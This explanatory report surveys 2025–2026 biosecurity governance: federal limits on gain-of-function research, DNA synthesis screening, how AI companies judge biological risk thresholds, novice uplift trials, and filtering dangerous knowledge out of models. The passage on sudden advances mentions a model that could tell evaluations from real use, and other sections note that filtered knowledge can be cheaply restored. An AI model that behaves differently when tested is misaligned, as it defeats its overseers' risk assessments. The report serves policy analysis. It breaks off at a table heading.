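These penalties can apply to honest mistakes as well as lies. If a project unexpectedly appears to meet the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. The institution may lose its funding if the scientist fails to recognise the danger. The penalties strongly encourage caution, but they may also lead scientists to report or abandon harmless projects where the definition is vague.

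### Privately funded and computational research

The funding ban and the independent review apply only to federally funded research. An institution that receives federal life-science money must also check its other projects and report any dangerous or potentially dangerous ones to its main funding agency each year. The Boston University experiment, which the university said it had done without federal funds, might now appear in such a report, but it would still not need the review body's approval.

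The policy is voluntary for companies that take no federal money, though ignoring it may affect their eligibility for federal funds later. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) cites an estimate that the government funded about 75 per cent of life-sciences research in late 2024, so a substantial share is not covered. The government concedes in a footnote that it would need legislation to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research, and leaves the question to an interagency working group.

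The policy also lets scientists use federal money for purely computational research, including developing models and software and designing new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves an "entity of concern". That term covers foreign countries, institutions and individuals that the government considers a threat. If a proposal includes making the designed agent in a laboratory, the ordinary rules apply.

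There are good reasons to draw the line there. A design on a computer cannot infect anyone, and the same models can help scientists develop vaccines. But the policy's definition of societal harm includes information hazards, which are information that could cause harm if it spread. A design or a trained model can be an information hazard before anyone handles a pathogen, and the person who later uses it may have no federal grant.

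The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had warned that AI could give malicious actors new ways to synthesise harmful pathogens, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Under the life sciences policy, an interagency group will monitor developments where biology and AI meet. The government addressed AI model testing separately, in an executive order of June 2026.

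### What researchers can publish

The policy places few direct restrictions on publication. If a journal asks, authors must describe the precautions they took, any limits on information that were a condition of their funding, and the status of their institution's review. Journals "should consider" special procedures for potentially dangerous research but do not have to adopt them.

The more effective measures come before the research begins. A plan for reducing a project's risks can include cybersecurity, limits on who receives materials and technology, and early notice to journals. In the H5N1 dispute, officials considered the risks of publication only after the authors had submitted their papers. A plan agreed before funding should prevent that delay. Partial publication failed because there was no system for sharing sensitive details only with approved scientists, and the policy does not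 create one.

### The case for the policy and the objections

Jay Bhattacharya, NIH's director, promised strong and transparent oversight at his confirmation hearing. His *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (Bhattacharya, 2026) presents the policy as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research, backed by independent assessment and enforcement. He notes that work with biological agents can carry inherent risk even with strong safeguards. This is the best argument for a ban, because even a small chance that containment fails may be too much for some experiments if the worst outcome is a pandemic.

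HHS's preparedness office, ASPR, claims in its summary of the policy that "a single, clear standard" has replaced several complex and subjective ones. Scientists disagree about whether it is clear. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, as saying that the ways officials could implement the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". That seems right, because one agency could treat adapting a new virus to mice as routine and another could send it for review, without either misreading the text.

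The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objects mainly to the policy's breadth. It warns that shutting down the broadly defined categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, would rather the government invested in safe facilities and training. That would reduce accidents but not stop anyone from misusing a published result.

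Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports similar fears about preparedness among infectious-disease and biosafety experts. The government answers that the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products and countermeasures. But unlike P3CO, the new policy does not exclude surveillance and vaccine development from review, so a vaccine laboratory may have to go through months of review to establish that its work is acceptable.

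Gigi Gronvall, the Johns Hopkins biosafety specialist who had doubted NSABB's plans in 2023, told Reardon she thinks the policy is "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" involving infectious diseases. The intention is hard to prove, but the effect is plausible. During the 2014 pause, many researchers stopped work because they were unsure whether the rules covered it, even though they did not face a five-year funding ban for guessing wrong.

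### Implementation by December 2026

The policy gave agencies 90 days to establish the review body and 120 days to issue guidance to research institutions, which had 180 days to set up their own committees. Those deadlines fell on 18 October 2026, 17 November 2026 and 16 January 2027. (Another passage in the policy gives agencies 180 days for their guidance.)

The new system appears not to have been working by early December. In *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries as late as 16 November, Harvard Medical School still told institutions to watch for agency guidance on the policy. It is not publicly clear whether the review body existed.

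Research that NIH had flagged as potentially dangerous was apparently still on hold 19 months after the executive order. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) had said that the suspension would end once both the guidance and the review body were in place. As with the 2014 pause, any delay by officials prolonged the suspension.

### Screening DNA orders

Even if the government allows people to design dangerous agents on a computer, it can still try to stop them from making those agents. Scientists often buy DNA from companies that make sequences to order. Companies that screen orders check whether the sequence is linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and whether the customer is legitimate.

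The idea of screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids is much older than current AI models. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Companies later began screening voluntarily. In April 2024 OSTP required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy from suppliers that screen, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Executive Order 14292 then required OSTP to revise or replace those rules also.

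On 3 June 2026 a group of AI executives, scientists and former officials called on Congress to make screening mandatory for all suppliers. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI and David Baker, a winner of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*. (IFP, the Institute for Progress, is a think tank that helped organise the letter.)

GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reproduces the letter's text. The signatories point out that AI systems now outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields. They call the evidence about present threats "genuinely mixed", but think AI may help people who want weapons overcome the lack of knowledge that has kept them from getting any. They also want suppliers to record orders so that investigators can trace a threat that gets past screening.

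Screening has an important advantage over safeguards on AI models because it works the same way whichever model the customer used, including open-weight models. It also doesn't restrict legitimate users of the models. However, it can stop only plans that involve buying synthetic DNA or the machines that make it, and only if the screening software detects the danger. AI companies also have an interest in a control whose costs fall on another industry, though that does not make them wrong. Major American DNA suppliers support a law too, since companies that screen must compete with others that save money by not doing so.

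The White House issued new screening rules on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the executive order's deadline, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA and RNA. They must also check who is buying, alert the authorities to flagged orders and keep their records for at least eight years. The rules also cover benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. These machines must generally not run any job that an approved screening system has not authorised.

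The earlier rules relied mainly on suppliers to declare that they complied. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now set standards and test screening systems against them. NIH published its guidance on these rules within eight days. NIH-funded researchers must use approved suppliers for synthetic DNA and RNA from July 2027 and for synthesisers from October 2027. The 2024 requirements stay in force until then.

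Like the policy on pathogen research, the new rules depend on federal funding, so they do not cover private buyers. Weathers (2025) notes in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* that the executive order set a 180-day deadline for legislative proposals on screening outside federal funding. NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills into a law covering every supplier, and to have NIST test screening systems against AI-designed sequences.

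Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar have proposed mandatory screening for every company that sells to American customers, with audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market, without waiting for an international agreement. She also warns that industry could gain too much influence over the rules. Until Congress passes a law, suppliers that sell only to private customers can largely decide for themselves whether to screen.

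## How AI companies decide that a model has crossed a biological risk threshold

Under P3CO, officials reviewed experiments before they began. An AI company checking a model for biological risk uses its own rules to judge something it has already built and usually wants to sell. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has publicly explained a series of these decisions since May 2025, so its record shows how such rules work in practice.

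### From a threshold to a release rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers known types of weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results.

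The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main obstacle to developing them. The policy describes a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. Without advanced AI, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses CB-2 if the team could use it instead of that specialist.

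Anthropic's staff make an overall judgement about whether a model has crossed a biological risk threshold, using evidence from question sets, computer-based tasks and exercises with human participants. The company's policy does not list decisive tests because Anthropic thinks it cannot yet specify them in advance.

At CB-1, Anthropic promises to keep at least the protections it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which include safety classifiers, exemptions for vetted users, a continual search for jailbreaks, and security controls. At CB-2, it promises to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to the most worrying threats. Reaching either threshold does not bar Anthropic from releasing a model.

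Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and whether its plans can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic needs approval from both the board and the Trust only if its case relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose much of the risk.

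OpenAI set similar thresholds in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating known threats. It reaches the "Critical" level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process through connected equipment without human involvement. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

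Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 had a single level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. A model reached it if it would help people with low to medium resources enough to increase expected harm on a severe scale. This criterion is closer to what the public cares about, but it is harder to test because expected harm also depends on how many people would try to cause it.

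The companies also have to choose a baseline for measuring uplift. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021 for its High level, and Anthropic compares it with the best AI models of 2023 for its CB-2 threshold. A fixed date is sensible because, with a moving baseline, a company could release a series of models, each only slightly more helpful than the last, and truthfully say each time that the new one added little.

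### From Claude Opus 4 to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under this policy in May 2025, after testing it with uplift trials, expert probing and a range of biology tasks. The tests had not shown that the model was dangerous, but its *System card* reports that Anthropic could not rule out the degree of uplift that called for ASL-3 safeguards, so the company applied them.

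By June 2026 the difficult judgement was whether a model had crossed the higher threshold, CB-2. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic offers the same underlying model in two forms. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic treated Mythos 5, released that June, as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

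In 2025, Anthropic was unsure whether Opus 4 had crossed the biological risk threshold, and treated it as if it had. In 2026 it was also unsure about Mythos 5, but concluded that the model had not crossed. Anthropic still widened the biology safeguards on the public version, Fable 5, so the two decisions differed less in practice than in their conclusions.

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower threshold, CB-1, meaning that it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. This went further than in 2025, when the company had only been unable to rule danger out. The judgment was still an inference from tests, since no ethical test could have a novice make a real weapon. Anthropic held "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of CB-2.

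Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Its test results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1, and it had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The evidence for placing Opus 5.5 at CB-1 was therefore largely that it resembled a model Anthropic had already placed there.

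In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary by a regular reviewer of these documents, agrees with the decision and quotes some of the evidence. In an exercise with two scenarios, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no submission to date had scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how novel its ideas were.

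The exercise shows that the model can save skilled people a great deal of time, but not that it can lead them to a workable design. Because the participants were trying to succeed, their low feasibility scores are evidence that the model has not crossed the CB-2 threshold. That evidence is not conclusive, since a well-funded team would have months rather than hours. Participants also ran into problems with the product and its tools that had little to do with the model's ability and that a determined team could probably solve. The results support the view that Mythos 5.2 probably could not replace a rare specialist, but they do not rule out that it could.

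It is unclear how much would have changed if Anthropic had decided otherwise. Its main promise at CB-2 is to protect against a wider range of uses, and it had already released Opus 5.5 and recent Fable models with expanded biological safeguards. The decision probably matters most for vetted biomedical researchers, who can use Mythos with looser safeguards, because protection there depends more on the vetting and on the model's limits.

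### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Anthropic runs its own exercises. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices in a real biology laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

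The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff gave them safety training but no technical instruction, and the assessors did not know which group each participant was in. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, without safety classifiers.

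The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) did, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

Some of the other results favoured AI. In growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, though it was significant among participants who attended nearly all the sessions. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

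Because few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI raised the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome they registered in advance.

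### What the trial can and cannot exclude

A finding of no significant difference can mean that a treatment does nothing or that the study was too small to detect its effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, but participants in both groups found the work much harder than expected. Because so few succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

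The confidence interval for the main outcome therefore includes both the relative effect that the researchers designed the trial to find and a large negative effect. The results don't rule out that AI doubled a novice's chance of success on the core tasks, but they make a tripling unlikely.

The trial is much more informative about absolute rates. Given four successes among 77 people, the true success rate for similar people with the same help is very unlikely to exceed about 13 per cent. This rules out the possibility that mid-2025 models would let most novices do this work in eight weeks. The work was also easier than it would be for an attacker, because the trial supplied an equipped laboratory and materials and split the process into separate tasks.

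Whether a doubling would matter depends on the starting risk, as it did with Gryphon's relative estimates for pathogen research. A trial of novices cannot measure that risk, because it does not show how many people would try to make a weapon.

The trial also partly tests Anthropic's decision about Opus 4. It suggests that the models of that time, including Opus 4, were not transforming what novices could do in a laboratory. But it was published nine months after the release and still could not exclude a doubling, so Anthropic's claim in May 2025 that it could not rule out a significant effect was reasonable.

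The result does not carry over to the models of late 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst risk from the most advanced models. Some of the obstacles they found were shortcomings of the 2025 models, which often gave wrong technical answers in one of the harder tasks. Better models could remove that obstacle, but others may last longer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because people learn manual skills better from watching than from reading. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

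*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI models with experts on three computer-based tasks that needed both biology and programming. The experts had doctorates or equivalent experience, and up to five hours for each task. Every model that attempted a task beat the median expert on it, although some models refused the most sensitive task. The experts' average scores were only 20 to 33 per cent, partly because of programming mistakes, so a model could beat them without mastering the tasks. The models did worst on the task that called for new ideas, an area in which Anthropic also found weaknesses in its own models.

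In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) compare the laboratory trial with another 2026 study, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. Their review concludes that uplift exists but mainly affects digital work. It also cites an analysis arguing that researchers have overstated practical skill as a barrier. A company that relied only on benchmarks would probably overestimate the danger from novices, but relying on the 2025 trial could lead it to underestimate the danger from people who already have laboratory skills and need help with planning and design.

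### Companies as judges of their own models

A company has a conflict of interest when it judges its own model, which is a reason to have someone else check the result, but Anthropic's policy leaves the decision to its executives. The policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed a separate threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. The Trust can ask for a review in other cases, but crossing CB-2 does not by itself require one.

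Anthropic has sometimes acted against its commercial interest. It applied stricter safeguards to Opus 4 on uncertain evidence, and later extended its biology safeguards to models it considered below CB-2. These decisions count in its favour, but outsiders know the evidence behind them mostly from the company's own account.

Outside testing is the more substantial answer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says external evaluators, including Frontier Design and METR, tested the model before release. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. However, Anthropic's summaries for Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5 cite outside testing to support their conclusions about automated AI research, but not those about biology.

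In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

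Evaluators inside a company can see failed tests and internal disagreements that never reach a published report, which is an improvement on testing a finished model for a few days. But none of these four organisations specialises in biology, although a METR researcher was a senior author of the trial by Hong and colleagues. The evaluators also cannot stop a release. For the biological thresholds, it would help to embed people who have run laboratory trials and to let them publish their own judgement on whether a model has crossed one.

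### Thresholds that move

Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The February version dropped the promise to keep its models' risks acceptable regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development.

An essay defending the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the company still promises at least ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever competitors do. That promise is useful, but it commits Anthropic to a minimum level of effort and no longer to keeping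 risk below a set level.

The change to CB-2 in May 2026 is more troubling because of its timing. The earlier wording concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas, a database that tracks changes to companies' terms. Under the new wording, a model crosses the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists through the whole process of developing a new weapon. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic called this a clarification, but Anthropic wrote in its own list of changes that it "revises our threshold" to fit the threat better.

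Replacing a leading expert sounds harder than helping a team that already has experts. Weeks after the change, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, while accepting that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards in place. The old wording might have covered Mythos 5, although Anthropic did not say that the model could help with new kinds of weapon.

A good argument for the new wording is that "significantly help" is vague, as "reasonably anticipated" was under P3CO, and that a test can come closer to showing whether a team still needs a specialist. A company can also learn that it set a threshold in the wrong place. But when a model is close to the threshold, outsiders cannot easily tell an honest correction from a convenient one. Anthropic could reduce suspicion by assessing its next few models under both the old and new wording and publishing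 both results.

### Sudden advances

A company that honestly applies a fixed threshold may still notice too late that a model has crossed it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's tests record modest improvements from one model to the next, and doubts they would reveal a step change in advance. He also complains that the company does not say what result would have put Mythos 5.2 over the threshold. Without that information, the company could reach the same conclusion about the next model despite a higher score, and nobody outside could show that the conclusion was wrong.

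MCNAIR's review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 criticises Anthropic's dependence on exercises that need a lot of human work. Most of the case that the model had not reached CB-2 rested on its poor strategic judgement and ideas in such exercises. To the reviewers' knowledge, Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026. Exercises with people are slow, and Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between June and November. The trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks to run and another six months to publish. Automated tests are faster, but they cannot measure further improvement once models get perfect scores, as some did on two of the three tasks in *ABC-Bench*.

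A dangerous model could also look weaker than it is if it recognises a test and behaves differently. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that this earlier model could often tell an evaluation from real use, even when it did not say so. He agrees that this had not yet distorted the results much.

Companies can act before a model reaches the threshold, as Anthropic did with its expanded safeguards. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes doing this systematically. Companies would keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels between them, based on how far a model removes the obstacles that stop people from making weapons. They could set a precaution for each level in writing before testing. A company would then have less to do when a sudden advance came, though the levels would not predict one.

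Companies can also learn from how people use a model after release. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. This suggests that companies may also have to guard against trained scientists, but the largest public laboratory trial studied only novices. The incident does not show that Claude gave the scientists an ability they lacked.

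## Removing dangerous knowledge before publishing a model

Anthropic could block the scientists it caught in September 2026 because Claude was running on the company's own computers. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot block users this way, so any protection has to be in the model before release. The most thorough protection would be a model without the dangerous ability. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 suggest that developers can remove some kinds of dangerous knowledge, even though it is not a defect, but mostly cannot remove general skills.

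### Leaving knowledge out or suppressing it later

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. A developer can try to prevent a model from learning about a subject by removing documents about it from that text, which is called data filtering. The alternative, unlearning, is to train a finished model further to suppress what it knows about the subject.

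Unlearning is easier to try because the developer does not have to train a new model, but the results tend to be shallow. Rathi and Radford (2026) explain in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that models are not organised so that one capability can be removed cleanly. Filtering the training data avoids this problem, but the developer has to decide what is dangerous before training begins and may have to retrain the model to correct a mistake.

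### The "Deep Ignorance" experiment

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering on biology. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same text. Their full filter had two stages:

1. A program searched each document for terms typical of papers on risky biology. More than 90 per cent of documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look.
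2. A small AI classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and removed those it judged hazardous.

This filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had caught, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents.

The researchers tested the models with expert-written multiple-choice questions, a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge useful to a weapon-maker. Such tests are easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent, when guessing would score 25. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model never saw the options side by side. In that format the filtered models did no better than chance, and they showed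 no overall loss in subjects outside biology.

The filtered models also withstood more than ten times as much tampering as models in which the researchers had suppressed the knowledge after training. Teaching a model false biology worked less well and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even wrong text made them more familiar with the subject.

These were small models, well below the leading ones of the time, and the questions tested recall rather than the ability to plan a project. The filtered models could also use hazardous information if someone included it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find that information by searching may not gain much from the model. This is only partly reassuring. In the study of computer-based tasks that Chan and colleagues cite, novices with AI did much better than novices with only the internet, so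 models evidently do more than look things up.

For a closed model, this limitation could be useful. The developer could offer everyone a model that lacks the sensitive knowledge, and let only vetted users connect the model to a separate library that contains it.

### Results from larger and newer experiments

Filtering out whole documents discards useful text when an otherwise harmless document contains one sensitive passage. It also misses material scattered through the documents that remain. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from stray phrases in English documents. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. They could not afford to train models large enough to be dangerous, so they tested this by trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology.

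After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, though this trend among small models may not continue in much larger ones. The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, although some researchers had worried that a model must understand a danger to decline to help with it.

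Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, both filtered the text and actively suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining. In a model with one billion parameters, the knowledge was, by their measure, more than 20 times as hard to regain as after filtering alone.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping the hazardous knowledge in the model but making the model withhold it unless the developer's software adds a special marker. This could suit trusted access, since one model could serve both the public and vetted users. The paper warns that the knowledge remains in the model, so someone who bypasses the mechanism could still reach it. The method also relies on the developer running the model, so it does little for models released with open weights.

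### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Some biology models learn from genetic sequences instead of prose. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its partners released one called Evo 2 in February 2025. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain that they trained it on 9.3 trillion base pairs of DNA but left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

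The exclusion worked as intended. Evo 2's predictions about mutations in human viruses showed no correlation with laboratory measurements, and its output was effectively random when testers tried to make it generate proteins from dangerous human viruses. The model remained competitive with leading models on human and bacterial proteins. The developers then published the weights, code and training data, with a warning that further training might bypass the exclusion.

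Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied the same safeguard more systematically. They trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral data. Larger models were better at predicting the effects of mutations. Removing viral data cut this improvement to 36 per cent of its original size on viral proteins, but preserved 99 per cent of it on other proteins.

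Removed knowledge can sometimes be restored, however, and in this case restoring it cost less than $80 in computing time. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard, and that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary. Their tests measured skill with viral proteins, and nobody has yet established how much a given loss of skill reduces the danger.

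One developer's restraint also does not bind others. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* describes models that did learn from human pathogens. It argues that the risk is much lower than with generative genomic models such as Evo, because its models analyse sequences and are not designed to generate new ones.

### Narrow knowledge and general skill

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of the training documents. They do not expect it to work for broad tendencies, such as writing abusive text, which require no specialised knowledge.

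Skills that come from general ability are also hard to filter out. A developer could remove every article about hacking, but the model could still find flaws in a program using the same ability to analyze code that makes it useful to programmers. None of the experiments above removed a skill of this kind.

Dangerous work in biology depends on general skills as well as biological knowledge. The tasks that Liu and colleagues set, which the open-weight models they tested seldom refused, needed programming as well as biology. Removing virology papers would leave the programming skill intact. Filtering probably hinders novices most, because they lack facts that specialists already know. A skilled team can supply the facts itself and mainly wants help with reasoning and design. Filtering is therefore better suited to the risk behind Anthropic's lower biological threshold, CB-1, than to the risk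 behind the higher one, CB-2.

Filtering can also serve purposes unrelated to safety. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use the tools of AI alignment, warns that the same methods can remove historical events or political viewpoints. Someone who filters a public dataset can also affect every model that other developers train on it, without those developers knowing. Developers therefore have good reason to publish what their filters are meant to remove. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies said they filtered their data, but none said precisely what they had removed or how well the filtering had worked.

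### Why open weights resemble a published paper

A company that runs its own model can improve the filters, close a user's account or shut the model down. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) explains that the company loses all these options once people have downloaded the weights, and can no longer see how they use the model.

Journals also could not take back the H5N1 papers once they were published, and filtering resembles the redaction that the NSABB first proposed. But an AI company can publish a filtered model and let vetted users access the unfiltered one on the company's computers, whereas in 2012 there was no system for giving the full papers only to approved scientists.

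OpenAI had to make such a decision in August 2025, when it released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. Its researchers first studied how dangerous the model could become if someone tampered with it. According to Zhang, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, then OpenAI's leading closed model, on a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological risk. The best models on that test came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. OpenAI's researchers concluded that the release could make new biological capabilities available. But other open models, including DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, scored about as well as gpt-oss.

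That comparison is a reasonable argument for the release, since withholding gpt-oss would have denied attackers little. But the baseline moves with each release, so every developer can use the same argument in turn. Both open and closed models have also improved a great deal since August 2025, so the results are of little use for judging the risk of publishing a leading model in late 2026.

OpenAI was right to ask what other people could turn the model into, because an open model's refusals are weak evidence of safety. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on an open model released that October, also reports tests of versions without refusals. Neither those nor the ordinary versions gave useful dual-use information in the cases tested. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026) argues that tests before release should also account for what a biology model could gain from additional data.

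### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open models determines how long a company can keep a capability out of general circulation by withholding its model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On the index it used, which combines many tests, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of the lag was three months.

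The gap is wider in computer security. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that open models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

An average over public tests may also understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. One likely explanation is that some developers tune their models to tests they can see. Private tests are probably the better guide to how a model will handle an unfamiliar problem.

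A company that withholds a new cyber capability can therefore expect defenders to have roughly half a year before an open model matches it. That estimate comes from past averages, and a single unexpected release could shorten the time. In late October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 per version attacked. Cheap, capable models like this make it riskier to install a fix late.

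### Tiered access to pathogen data

If developers cannot reliably keep knowledge out of a published model, governments could restrict the data that the knowledge comes from. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, and *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black et al., 2026) made the case to a wider scientific audience in *Science*. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed the general idea of data controls after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering.

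| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
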